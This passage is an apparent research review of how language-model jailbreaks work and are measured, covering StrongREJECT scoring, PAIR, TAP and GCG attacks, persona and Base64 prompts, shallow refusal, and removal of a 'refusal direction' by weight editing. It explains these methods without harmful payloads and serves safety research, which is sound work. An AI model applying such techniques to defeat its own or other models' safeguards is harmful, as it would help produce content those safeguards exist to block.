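Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a judge decide whether each reply refuses and rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The program then rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1.

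score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. A reply that doesn't refuse and gets a 2 for being specific and a 3 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38. A yes-or-no judge would count that reply as either a success or a failure.

Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak and compared several automatic judges with the median human rating. The table shows how far each judge overstated harm on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the reverse order.

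| Judge | Average overstatement | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's scoring instructions | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.01 | 0.85 |

Phrase matching's ranking correlated negatively with the human ranking. The scoring instructions from the PAIR paper, which TAP also used, overstated harm too. But TAP counts only the top score as a success, so the 0.15 does not apply directly to its results.

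Part of the overstatement seems to come from the jailbreaks themselves. Souly and colleagues tested 37 kinds of jailbreak on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that any change in its answers would reflect ability rather than willingness. They also wrapped ordinary exam questions in the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at ending refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower answer quality the most. There were exceptions, including PAIR. PAIR and a method that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques were among the most effective of the 37 under StrongREJECT scoring. GCG suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B.

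An explanation based on refusal covers only the first factor in the formula. It can account for how a prompt stops the model from declining, but not for whether the model can still give a specific and convincing answer.

Souly and colleagues designed the judge they were testing, but a later comparison supports their findings. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six judges against human labels on two datasets, using the same underlying model for each judge. StrongREJECT was one of the two strongest, along with a method that breaks the request into smaller criteria. All six did worse on the dataset without outright refusals, where the judge has to decide whether a cooperative reply contains anything harmful. StrongREJECT is also biased toward higher scores, because under the rubric printed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge must give the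 higher rating when in doubt.

### The gap between attacker and target

PAIR and TAP depend on the attacker model's skill, which has grown quickly since 2023, but the targets have improved too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured both effects together in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part. They then ran PAIR, TAP and two related attacks on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 50 HarmBench requests and up to 25 attempts at each.

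More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. As a measure of capability, Panfilov and colleagues used the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They defined the gap between two models with the logit, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The middle of their fitted curves is:

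logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When the two models are equally capable, the gap is 0 and the predicted success rate is 31%. If the attacker scores 62% and the target scores 80%, the gap is about −0.9 and the predicted success rate falls to 9%. With the scores reversed, the predicted rate is 68%. Panfilov and colleagues fitted one such curve to the Qwen2.5 family of open models and found that it closely matched the results on commercial reasoning models they had left out of the fit.

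This forecast came true on new models, which is true of few accounts of jailbreaking. But it is based on capability, which may be a proxy for something else. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, though companies rarely publish how much. Four early Llama models, the three sizes of Llama-2 and Llama-3 8B, were far more robust than their exam scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the curve above. Llama-2 is also the open model that PAIR and TAP could hardly break. Panfilov and colleagues point out that it sometimes refuses harmless requests too, so part of its resistance may be a general readiness to refuse.

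A gap in exam scores also predicts attack success poorly when developers train the attacker specifically to write jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that now covers work up to 2026, describes such attackers with only 1 billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

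They found that, with a fixed attacker, a better judge inside the loop picked better single prompts but hardly changed the share of requests broken within 25 attempts. The judge that steers the search therefore matters little when the attacker can try many times, although the reported success rate still depends on the judge that gives the final verdict.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, used a simpler setup than PAIR or TAP. They gave one set of instructions to four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply, and had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. The target sees the whole conversation, whereas PAIR's target sees each message on its own. The test covered 70 harmful requests, and an attack counted as a success only if the reply scored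 5 on a harm scale from 0 to 5.

The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. At least one attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, against GPT-4o on 61%, against o4-mini on 34% and against Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, the highest success rate was about 4%, so most of the success came from the attackers' conversations.

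Qwen3 235B failed as an attacker because it often told the target what it was trying to do, and sometimes confused its role and began to defend against the attack. These problems would not show up in an exam score, so a model that scores well can still be a poor attacker.

### Commercial models in 2026

The largest recent test of PAIR and TAP on commercial models is a white paper by Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which covers three of Anthropic's models and 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four out of five judge models from different companies classified it as one.

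| Target | TAP | PAIR | TAP, only where the target replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 4.7% | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | not run | 12.1% |

These rates are far below the 60% that TAP reached on Claude 3 Opus in the original paper, but Franco used different requests and judges and a smaller search tree. The PAIR runs covered only some categories of request. Franco also used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may partly explain Fable 5.1's higher rate.

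The last column changes the comparison because Fable 5 often returned an empty reply, which can never count as harmful. Among prompts that got a non-empty reply, TAP succeeded almost equally often against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The empty replies may have come from the model or from a filter, so the table doesn't show which part of the system made Fable 5 harder to break.

Other current models are still easy to jailbreak. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports a 96% success rate for TAP on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. The requests and the judge again differ, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

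The white paper also suggests how much a search can exploit its own judge. When PAIR attacked Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes recorded by the judge inside the loop. For TAP on the same model, it confirmed 54%. The panel's members disagreed with each other, with the strictest rating 20% of all the replies they reviewed as harmful and the most lenient 66.5%. The panel reviewed only replies that the first judge had counted as successes, so it could remove false successes but not recover missed ones.

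For a different attack, which rewrites the request once, Franco read a random sample of the Fable 5.1 replies that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened by refusing, objecting or presenting the material as educational, and then mostly supplied the harmful content anyway. A phrase-matching judge would record many of these as refusals. They are also hard to explain if refusal is a single decision the model makes before its first word.

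## Early explanations drawn mostly from behaviour

Before Arditi and colleagues reported the refusal direction, researchers mostly explained jailbreaks by comparing prompts that worked with prompts that didn't. They disagreed about what goes wrong. A model might follow an instruction that conflicts with refusing, or fail to apply its safety training to an unfamiliar kind of input. It might also take on a character that wouldn't refuse, or start its reply by agreeing to the request. One prompt can do several of these things at once, so researchers had trouble telling the explanations apart by testing behaviour.

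### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. For example, an attacker can ask the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase. Instruction training favours writing the phrase, and once the phrase is there, a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

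The second is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers many more kinds of text than its safety training. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably included few or no harmful requests in that form. The model can understand such a request without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, and did not grade the quality of the answers. For some attacks they also made a control, which kept the form of the prompt but changed the part that was supposed to make the attack work. The table shows the share of on-topic answers.

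| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Asks for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Control: asks for a plain greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules out the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Only the reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
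| Most successful role-play template | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

The strongest combination did about as well on 317 new requests, with 93% on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude.

The controls support the competing-objectives explanation on GPT-4, although the samples are small. The agreeable opening worked for seven requests and the plain greeting for two. Wei and colleagues also concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, but this conclusion rests on a difference of one request on GPT-4, and the order is reversed on Claude.

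GPT-3.5 provides better evidence for mismatched generalisation. It could not follow Base64 reliably, and 91% of its replies to the Base64 attack were unclear. The attack worked only on models that could read the encoding, as the hypothesis predicts. Claude's role-play results also fit the hypothesis. Anthropic appeared to have trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and it refused every role-play attack, although other attacks still worked on it. It even refused a harmless request inside the role-play templates, so it was probably reacting to the template as well as the request.

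### What the two failures predict for suffixes and rewrites

If competing objectives explain GCG, a suffix should act as a disguised instruction to agree. The readable fragments in some suffixes fit this explanation. But the suffixes published in July 2023 worked far better than a plain cue to agree, so they must do something more.

If mismatched generalisation explains GCG, a suffix works because it makes the input unlike anything in safety training. But strangeness alone can't be enough, or random strings would work and attackers wouldn't need a long search. A more specific explanation is that the model treats the suffix as a kind of code. *From Stories to Features* (2026) offers some support for this, though only as a correlation in one open model, Qwen3-8B. Optimised suffixes shifted an internal feature for fulfilling requests written in cipher, and the shift was among the three largest.

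PAIR and TAP write ordinary prose, so competing objectives seem the more natural explanation for their success. Under this explanation, an appeal to logic or authority strengthens the model's tendency to follow the instruction, though the model may still detect that the request is harmful. But mismatched generalisation can also apply to prose, if safety training included the plain request but not the elaborate situation around it. If so, developers could fix this by training on similar situations, which might be why PAIR failed on Claude-2.

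Researchers can't use success rates to decide between these accounts, because the hypotheses only loosely describe what happens inside the model. Wei and colleagues describe mismatched generalisation as the model responding "without safety considerations". *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) applies the same term to a model that recognises the harm but fails to trigger a refusal. These failures differ inside the model but produce the same reply.

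Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, since GPT-4 and Claude are closed. Later work has not settled the question. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two failures a "prominent hypothesis". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining several techniques provide support for mismatched generalisation, but combining techniques can also add competing instructions.

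### The persona hypothesis

Jailbreaks may also work through role-play. A language model learns to imitate many writers and speakers, and safety training teaches it to answer as a careful assistant. A prompt that gives it a different character may produce that character's replies instead. This could happen even if the model identifies the request as harmful, because the new character may not care about harm.

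Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, used GPT-4 to write prompts that assign the target model a character likely to cooperate. They collected 1,935 replies from each target model across 43 categories of harm. The share that their judge classified as harmful rose from 0.23% to 42% on GPT-4, from 0.23% to 36% on Vicuna-33B and from 1.4% to 61% on Claude 2. The judge missed about a third of the harmful replies in a hand-labelled sample, so the true rates were probably higher.

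The result on Claude 2 is surprising because PAIR had no success on that model. The requests may explain much of the difference. One of Shah and colleagues' questions is about the roles of men and women in society, and a model can answer it harmlessly without refusing. Giving the model a hostile character changes the content of such an answer, so the experiment partly measures something other than a loss of refusal. The attacks were especially effective at producing xenophobic and sexist text and political disinformation.

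The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the persona, because the persona prompt adds instructions and length that the baseline lacked. Wei and colleagues explained a well-known role-play jailbreak by its dense instructions and the opening it required for each reply, without appealing to a change of persona. A better control would keep the instructions and the required opening but replace the cooperative persona with a cautious one.

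If the persona hypothesis is right, PAIR and TAP rewrites that change the assistant's character should work better than ones that only supply a reason or an authority. This fits PAIR's result on Vicuna, where the role-play approach alone did nearly as well as all three approaches together. However, a role-play prompt can leave the assistant's character unchanged and ask for harmful material as part of a story. The hypothesis predicts little about suffixes, because a meaningless string doesn't describe a character, although a search for strings that make the model begin its reply agreeably could in principle find one that makes it act like a compliant character.

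Internal measurements later provided stronger evidence for the idea. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a feature in a chat model that makes it reply like a comically evil character when researchers activate the feature artificially. The feature is more active on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind about 93% of the time. Persona jailbreaks therefore seem to form a distinct group in the model's activations, but the same result is evidence against a persona explanation for all jailbreaks.

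### The first-tokens hypothesis

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Their paper appeared in June 2024, the same month as the refusal-direction paper. The idea follows from how a model writes, one token at a time:

p(harmful reply) = p(opening) × p(rest, given the opening)

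Suppose a model without safety training gives a harmful opening a probability of 0.5 and, given that opening, the harmful remainder a probability of 0.8. The full response then has a probability of 0.4. Safety training could cut this to 0.0008 by lowering only the opening's probability, to 0.001. The model would then look safe in ordinary tests, but if an attacker obtained the opening by some other means, the harmful remainder would still have a probability of 0.8.

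Training can easily produce this pattern. People who write example replies rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. During preference training, a model that has already learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

Qi and colleagues first measured how much a refusing opening alone reduces harmful replies. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each reply with an apology and the beginning of a refusal. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

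They then compared each base model with its safety-trained version at every token of a harmful answer, using the KL divergence. If p and q are the probabilities that the trained and base models give to each possible next token, then:

KL divergence = Σ p × log(p / q)

The divergence is 0 when the models agree. If there are two possible tokens, and the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.8. Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so training had changed the start of the reply most.

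The strongest evidence comes from an intervention on Llama-2-7B-Chat. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give a harmful reply 42% of the time, and with forty tokens it did so 57% of the time. They then trained the model further on replies that begin harmfully and turn into refusals, and these rates fell to between 3% and 5%. GCG's success rate also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on the researchers' own set. Half of the safety examples in the new training were ordinary refusals from the first token, so some of the improvement against GCG may have come from extra safety training in general.

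The hypothesis fits suffixes well, because GCG searches for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely. It also predicts that a suffix will add little once the opening is in place. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports that GCG suffixes still increased the success rate on Gemma-2-2B after the researchers had supplied an agreeable opening, so a suffix does more than make that opening likely. When the researchers then stopped information from passing directly from the suffix to the closing template tokens, more than 60% of the successful attacks failed for most suffixes.

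Qi and colleagues did not test PAIR or TAP, but their account implies that a rewrite succeeds when it makes it natural for the reply to open with something other than a refusal, such as the first line of a story or a report. If so, forcing a refusal at the start of the reply should stop most successful rewrites, and supplying an agreeable opening should make many failed ones succeed. Ordinary black-box prompting allows neither test. The replies that Franco found, which object first and comply later, are hard to explain with this hypothesis.

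A model may still recognise harm deep into a reply even if its refusal is shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful replies with the template tokens that mark the assistant's turn and examined the activations at those tokens. Harmful and harmless cases became easier to separate as the reply went on. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes shallow refusal to models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written, and suggests that this tendency creates weaknesses beyond the opening of a reply.

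### An early look inside: harm recognised but not refused

*Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., October 2023) had already tested whether jailbreaks hide the harm from the model. It compared Vicuna-13B's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions and extracted a direction that separates the two groups. This direction classified new instructions as harmful or harmless with over 90% accuracy.

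The accuracy stayed above 90% when the researchers added a plain cue to agree or a GCG suffix, even though the suffix stopped most refusals. They concluded that the model still represented the instructions as harmful and that something else made it comply. They also strengthened the harmfulness signal during the computation and measured the effect on 250 harmful and 250 harmless instructions.

| Prompt | Harmful refused | Harmless followed | Harmful refused, signal strengthened | Harmless followed, signal strengthened |
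|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 99% | 94% | 99% | 88% |
| With a cue to agree | 65% | 98% | 84% | 96% |
| With a GCG suffix | 16% | 98% | 83% | 92% |

When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness signal, it could still produce refusals despite the suffix. In a second experiment, they changed refusal without deliberately altering that signal. Adding a direction for happiness to Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%, while adding one for sadness left it at 0%.

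These results are compatible with a separate refusal signal between the recognition of harm and the reply. A suffix could weaken that signal and leave recognition mostly intact. The competing-objectives explanation is also compatible with such a signal, since it holds that instruction-following prevails even though the model has detected harm. Mismatched generalisation fits only if the model recognises harm but this recognition fails to trigger refusal.

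However, classification accuracy can stay the same when the harmfulness signal weakens. Suppose harmful instructions score 8 on the harmfulness direction and harmless ones score 2, the classifier separates them at 5, and the model refuses anything above 7. A suffix that lowers the harmful score from 8 to 6 stops the refusal, but the classifier still gets every case right. Harmfulness and refusal would then be a single signal with two thresholds.

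Ball and colleagues point out that the measurement also covered only one model and two jailbreaks. They later found that successful jailbreaks lowered a harmfulness signal in most of the models they tested. But adding their harmfulness direction made models refuse harmless questions, so that direction may have included some of the refusal signal, which later researchers measured separately.

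## June 2024: refusal traced to one direction, and the test on a suffix

Arditi and colleagues first tried to find a refusal circuit, the set of model components that together produce a refusal. The usual methods gave them only a rough outline of one, as they explain in their April 2024 preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They turned to a simpler hypothesis, that many harmful requests activate the same internal feature and the model refuses whenever that feature is active. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

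The second prediction already had some support. *Representation Engineering* had increased refusals by strengthening a harmfulness signal, but had not reported the effect of removing it. The post also describes an earlier attempt to steer a model away from refusing, which changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions but did not stop it from refusing open-ended requests.

### Computing the direction

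The method compares 128 harmful requests, from AdvBench and similar collections, with 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on all of them and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each chat template token after the request. For each combination of layer and token, they averaged the harmful activations, averaged the harmless ones and subtracted:

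- μ = (1/128) × Σ x, summed over the harmful requests
- ν = (1/128) × Σ x, summed over the harmless requests
- r = μ − ν
- r̂ = r / |r|

The vector r̂ has length 1 and gives only the direction, while r also keeps the distance between the two averages. If activations had just two numbers, and the averages were (6, 7) for harmful requests and (3, 3) for harmless ones, r would be (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ would be (0.6, 0.8).

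Averaging removes much of what is specific to a single request, such as its topic, and keeps anything that differs consistently between the two sets. The models refuse nearly all of the harmful requests and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, so the subtraction cannot separate harm from refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the recipe to the newer models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse. That comparison targets refusal more directly, but the refused prompts will still be more harmful on average.

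A model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request yields 160 candidate vectors. To choose one, Arditi and colleagues tried each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They looked at the probability p that the reply would begin with a token typical of refusals, and turned it into a score:

refusal score = log(p / (1 − p))

The score is 0 when p is one half. They chose the vector whose removal lowered the average score on harmful requests the most, as long as it met three conditions:

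- adding it raises the average score on harmless requests above 0
- removing it barely changes the model's predictions on harmless requests, with a KL divergence below 0.1
- it comes from the first 80% of the layers

The last condition matters because a direction very close to the output might mainly make particular words more likely. The April post used a looser rule, choosing the vector only by how well removing it stopped refusals.

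For most models, the best vector came from the last token of the input, but for some, including the Llama-3 models, it came from an earlier template token. The choice of vector makes a large difference. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that for many models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, most candidate vectors had side effects too large for the method to work.

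### Adding it and removing it

The two interventions on an activation x are:

- adding the direction: x' = x + r
- removing the direction: x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

If r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), the projection r̂ᵀx is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the part to subtract is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). That leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along the direction is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so removing the direction again would change nothing. Adding r = (3, 4) to the original activation gives (8, 9), which raises the projection from 7 to 12.

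Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token, so that no later component could write it back into the residual stream. In a separate intervention, they added it at every token, but only at the layer where they had found it.

The added vector r is about as large as the difference that harmful requests produce by themselves, because adding it to the average harmless activation gives ν + (μ − ν) = μ, the average harmful activation at that layer and token. But the researchers measured that difference at one token and added it at all of them, so the total change is larger than anything a harmful request would cause.

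### Results on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues chose their 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals in every model. The researchers searched the replies for stock refusal phrases and also used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to check whether the content was unsafe.

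Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca. When the researchers asked Gemma 7B for five books on machine learning, it refused on the grounds that people could use machine learning for malicious purposes. This reason suggests that the direction may carry some sense of harm as well as a tendency to decline.

Removing the direction had little effect on most standard tests of ability. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. In reruns by Wollschläger and colleagues, Llama-3 8B's score fell from 52.8 to 48.7 and Gemma-2-2B's from 55.8 to 47.8. They also used gradients to find a direction that reduced these losses by 40% on average while controlling refusal about as well or better. The difference of averages therefore captures something besides refusal.

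Others have repeated the removal many times. Editing a model's weights so that no component can write along the direction makes the removal permanent. In a later comment on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a supervisor of the project counted about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names refer to an adaptation of this edit. The names don't prove that the edit worked, but the interest suggests that the result does not depend on one team's setup.

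### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Removing the direction tests whether refusal depends on it, and adding it tests whether it is enough to cause refusal. In that sense, the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models, but there may be other such directions, and some refusals may not depend on this one.

More than one direction can be necessary for refusal, just as two switches on the same wire must both be on for a light to work. Finding one doesn't show whether there is another. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for other directions whose removal stops refusal and whose addition causes it, and found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of all the positive mixtures of a few perpendicular directions, so a two-dimensional cone looks like one quadrant of a graph. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they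 tested, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly.

Perpendicular directions might still be parts of a single mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the original one, the original also became weaker in later layers, because the network's computations connect the two. They therefore set a stricter standard: removing either direction must not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer. They still found several directions that met this standard and controlled refusal. Removing each one stopped fewer refusals than removing the one before it, but removing four together from Gemma-2-2B stopped more than removing the original direction.

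A weakness of this search is that it used the original direction to produce its training examples. The researchers generated answers by removing that direction and refusals by adding it, then trained the new directions to reproduce those responses. They acknowledge that using the same examples for all the directions may have limited how different the mechanisms they found could be.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the claim by computing a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet steering a model with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing the directions left several components of refusal in place. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests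 from collections that mostly cover clear misuse, so their single direction may summarize that kind of refusal well and other kinds less well.

It is therefore safest to read "mediated by a single direction" as a claim that changing one direction is enough to switch most refusals on or off, even if the model uses more than one direction to produce them.

### Removing the direction compared with PAIR

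Arditi and colleagues also ran their permanently edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and compared the results with those of existing attacks. HarmBench's rules call for each model's default system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message. Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also leave out its system prompt, so the researchers tested the edited models with and without it.

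| Model | PAIR | GCG, one suffix per request | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 7.5% | 34.5% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 15.0% | 28.0% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.5% | 36.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 58.0% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 51.5% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 54.5% | no figure | 78.0% | 79.2% |

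On the Qwen models, removing the refusal direction had a success rate 21 to 33 percentage points higher than PAIR's. This fits the idea that PAIR weakens the same signal, but less completely.

The Llama-2 results fit this explanation less well. With the default system prompt, PAIR did better than removing the refusal direction on the 13B and 70B models, and GCG did better on all three. If these attacks worked only by lowering the refusal direction, none of them should beat an edit that removes it completely. Either the attacks also do something else, or the comparison favours them. PAIR and GCG search for a prompt that works for each request, while the test of the edited model tries each plain request only once. PAIR can also make a request milder.

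The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 127 of the 159 requests without its default system prompt and with only 36 when the prompt was included. That prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's contains no such instruction. Arditi and colleagues suspect that their edit disables the refusals learned in safety training but leaves the model able to follow instructions, including a written instruction to refuse. If they are right, a model can refuse a request without using the refusal direction.

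That matters for commercial chatbots, whose system prompts often run to many pages. A jailbreak may have to overcome these written instructions as well as trained refusal, and it could overcome the instructions without affecting the refusal direction. The table can't show how much of PAIR's success on Llama-2 came this way, because it includes no PAIR results without the system prompt.

These figures count only successes. Arditi and colleagues examined what happens inside a model for only one kind of attack, a suffix, and not for PAIR or TAP prompts.

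### One suffix on one small model

The test used Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of the 13 models, and a single adversarial suffix that reliably stopped it from refusing. The researchers took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token before the reply.

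The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. Since the random suffix caused no such drop, extra length and nonsense are not enough to cause it.

The suffix comes after the request, so it can't change what the model has registered about harm by the end of the request. It can only affect how the model uses that information at later tokens. This may help explain why *Representation Engineering* could still classify requests as harmful under a suffix that stopped most refusals, although that experiment used a different direction and a different model.

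To find out how the suffix lowers the signal, Arditi and colleagues looked at attention heads. Each attention component consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head decides separately how much to take from each earlier token. The residual stream is the sum of everything that the components write into it, so its projection onto the refusal direction is also a sum:

r̂ᵀx = r̂ᵀc₁ + r̂ᵀc₂ + … + r̂ᵀcₙ

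Here c₁ to cₙ are the contributions of the individual components, including the token's starting representation. If one head contributes 3, another contributes 2 and everything else adds up to −1, the total is 4 and the first head is the largest source. The researchers used these contributions to pick out the eight heads, among several hundred, that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction when the model read harmful requests.

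These heads took most of their information from the request when the suffix was random. When the suffix was adversarial, their attention moved from the request to the suffix, and their contributions along the refusal direction fell sharply. A plausible explanation is that the heads normally carry evidence of harm from the request to the end of the prompt, and that less of it arrives when they attend to the suffix instead.

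The experiment establishes the correlation well for this one case but does not settle the causal claim. Any suffix that replaces a refusal with an answer has to change the activations at the last token, and by the final layers a drop along the refusal direction is almost inevitable. Comparison with the random suffix can't rule this out, because that suffix differs from the adversarial one in its result as well as its wording. An optimised suffix that fails would be a better control. The researchers also did not restore the lost signal along this direction to see whether the refusals returned.

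Arditi and colleagues write that their analysis does not give a full mechanistic understanding of adversarial suffixes. They say their method of extracting the direction is probably not the best available, and they see the paper more as proof that such a direction exists than as a study of how to find it. They also consider each of their measures of the edited models' coherence flawed. In the April post, they wrote that they did not know how a model computes the direction from harmful text or how it turns the direction into the words of a refusal.

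### A larger study of attention hijacking

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* studied the shift of attention on a much larger scale. The researchers combined their 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B with 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier scored the replies from 0 to 1. They counted scores of at least 0.65 as successes and those up to 0.35 as failures. They repeated the main checks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B with 100 suffixes each.

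They first looked for the route by which a suffix affects the reply. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time, across all layers. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they blocked the route to the chat template tokens that precede the reply, but blocking the route to the reply only occasionally made one fail. The result held when they forced the reply to begin with filler such as spaces or punctuation.

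They then tried the reverse, pairing 300 failed prompts with successful ones that contained the same request and a different suffix. They copied the attention output at the template tokens from each successful prompt into the failed one, and most of the failed prompts then worked. Also copying the output at the first few tokens of the reply helped slightly more. So the attention output at the template tokens is usually enough to determine whether the suffix succeeds.

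Both experiments change all the information that passes through the template tokens. They show where the suffix acts, but they cannot by themselves show whether the refusal direction is the part of that information that matters.

To measure how strongly a suffix takes over, the researchers defined a dominance score. At each layer, the attention component writes a vector Y into the last template token. Y is the sum of contributions from all the earlier tokens and from the last token itself. If S is the part that comes from the suffix, then:

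dominance = (S · Y) / |Y|²

Suppose Y is (3, 4) and the suffix contributes (3, 3). The suffix's dominance is (9 + 12) / 25 = 0.84. If the request contributes the remaining (0, 1), its dominance is 4/25, or 0.16. The scores of all the parts always add up to 1.

The study compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of ending on the same 30 harmful requests: random text, pointless but readable sentences, instructions about style, demands for a harmless opening, and hand-written demands for an agreeable one. In the upper half of the network, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any of the others, and successful ones almost eliminated the request's contribution. The researchers call this hijacking.

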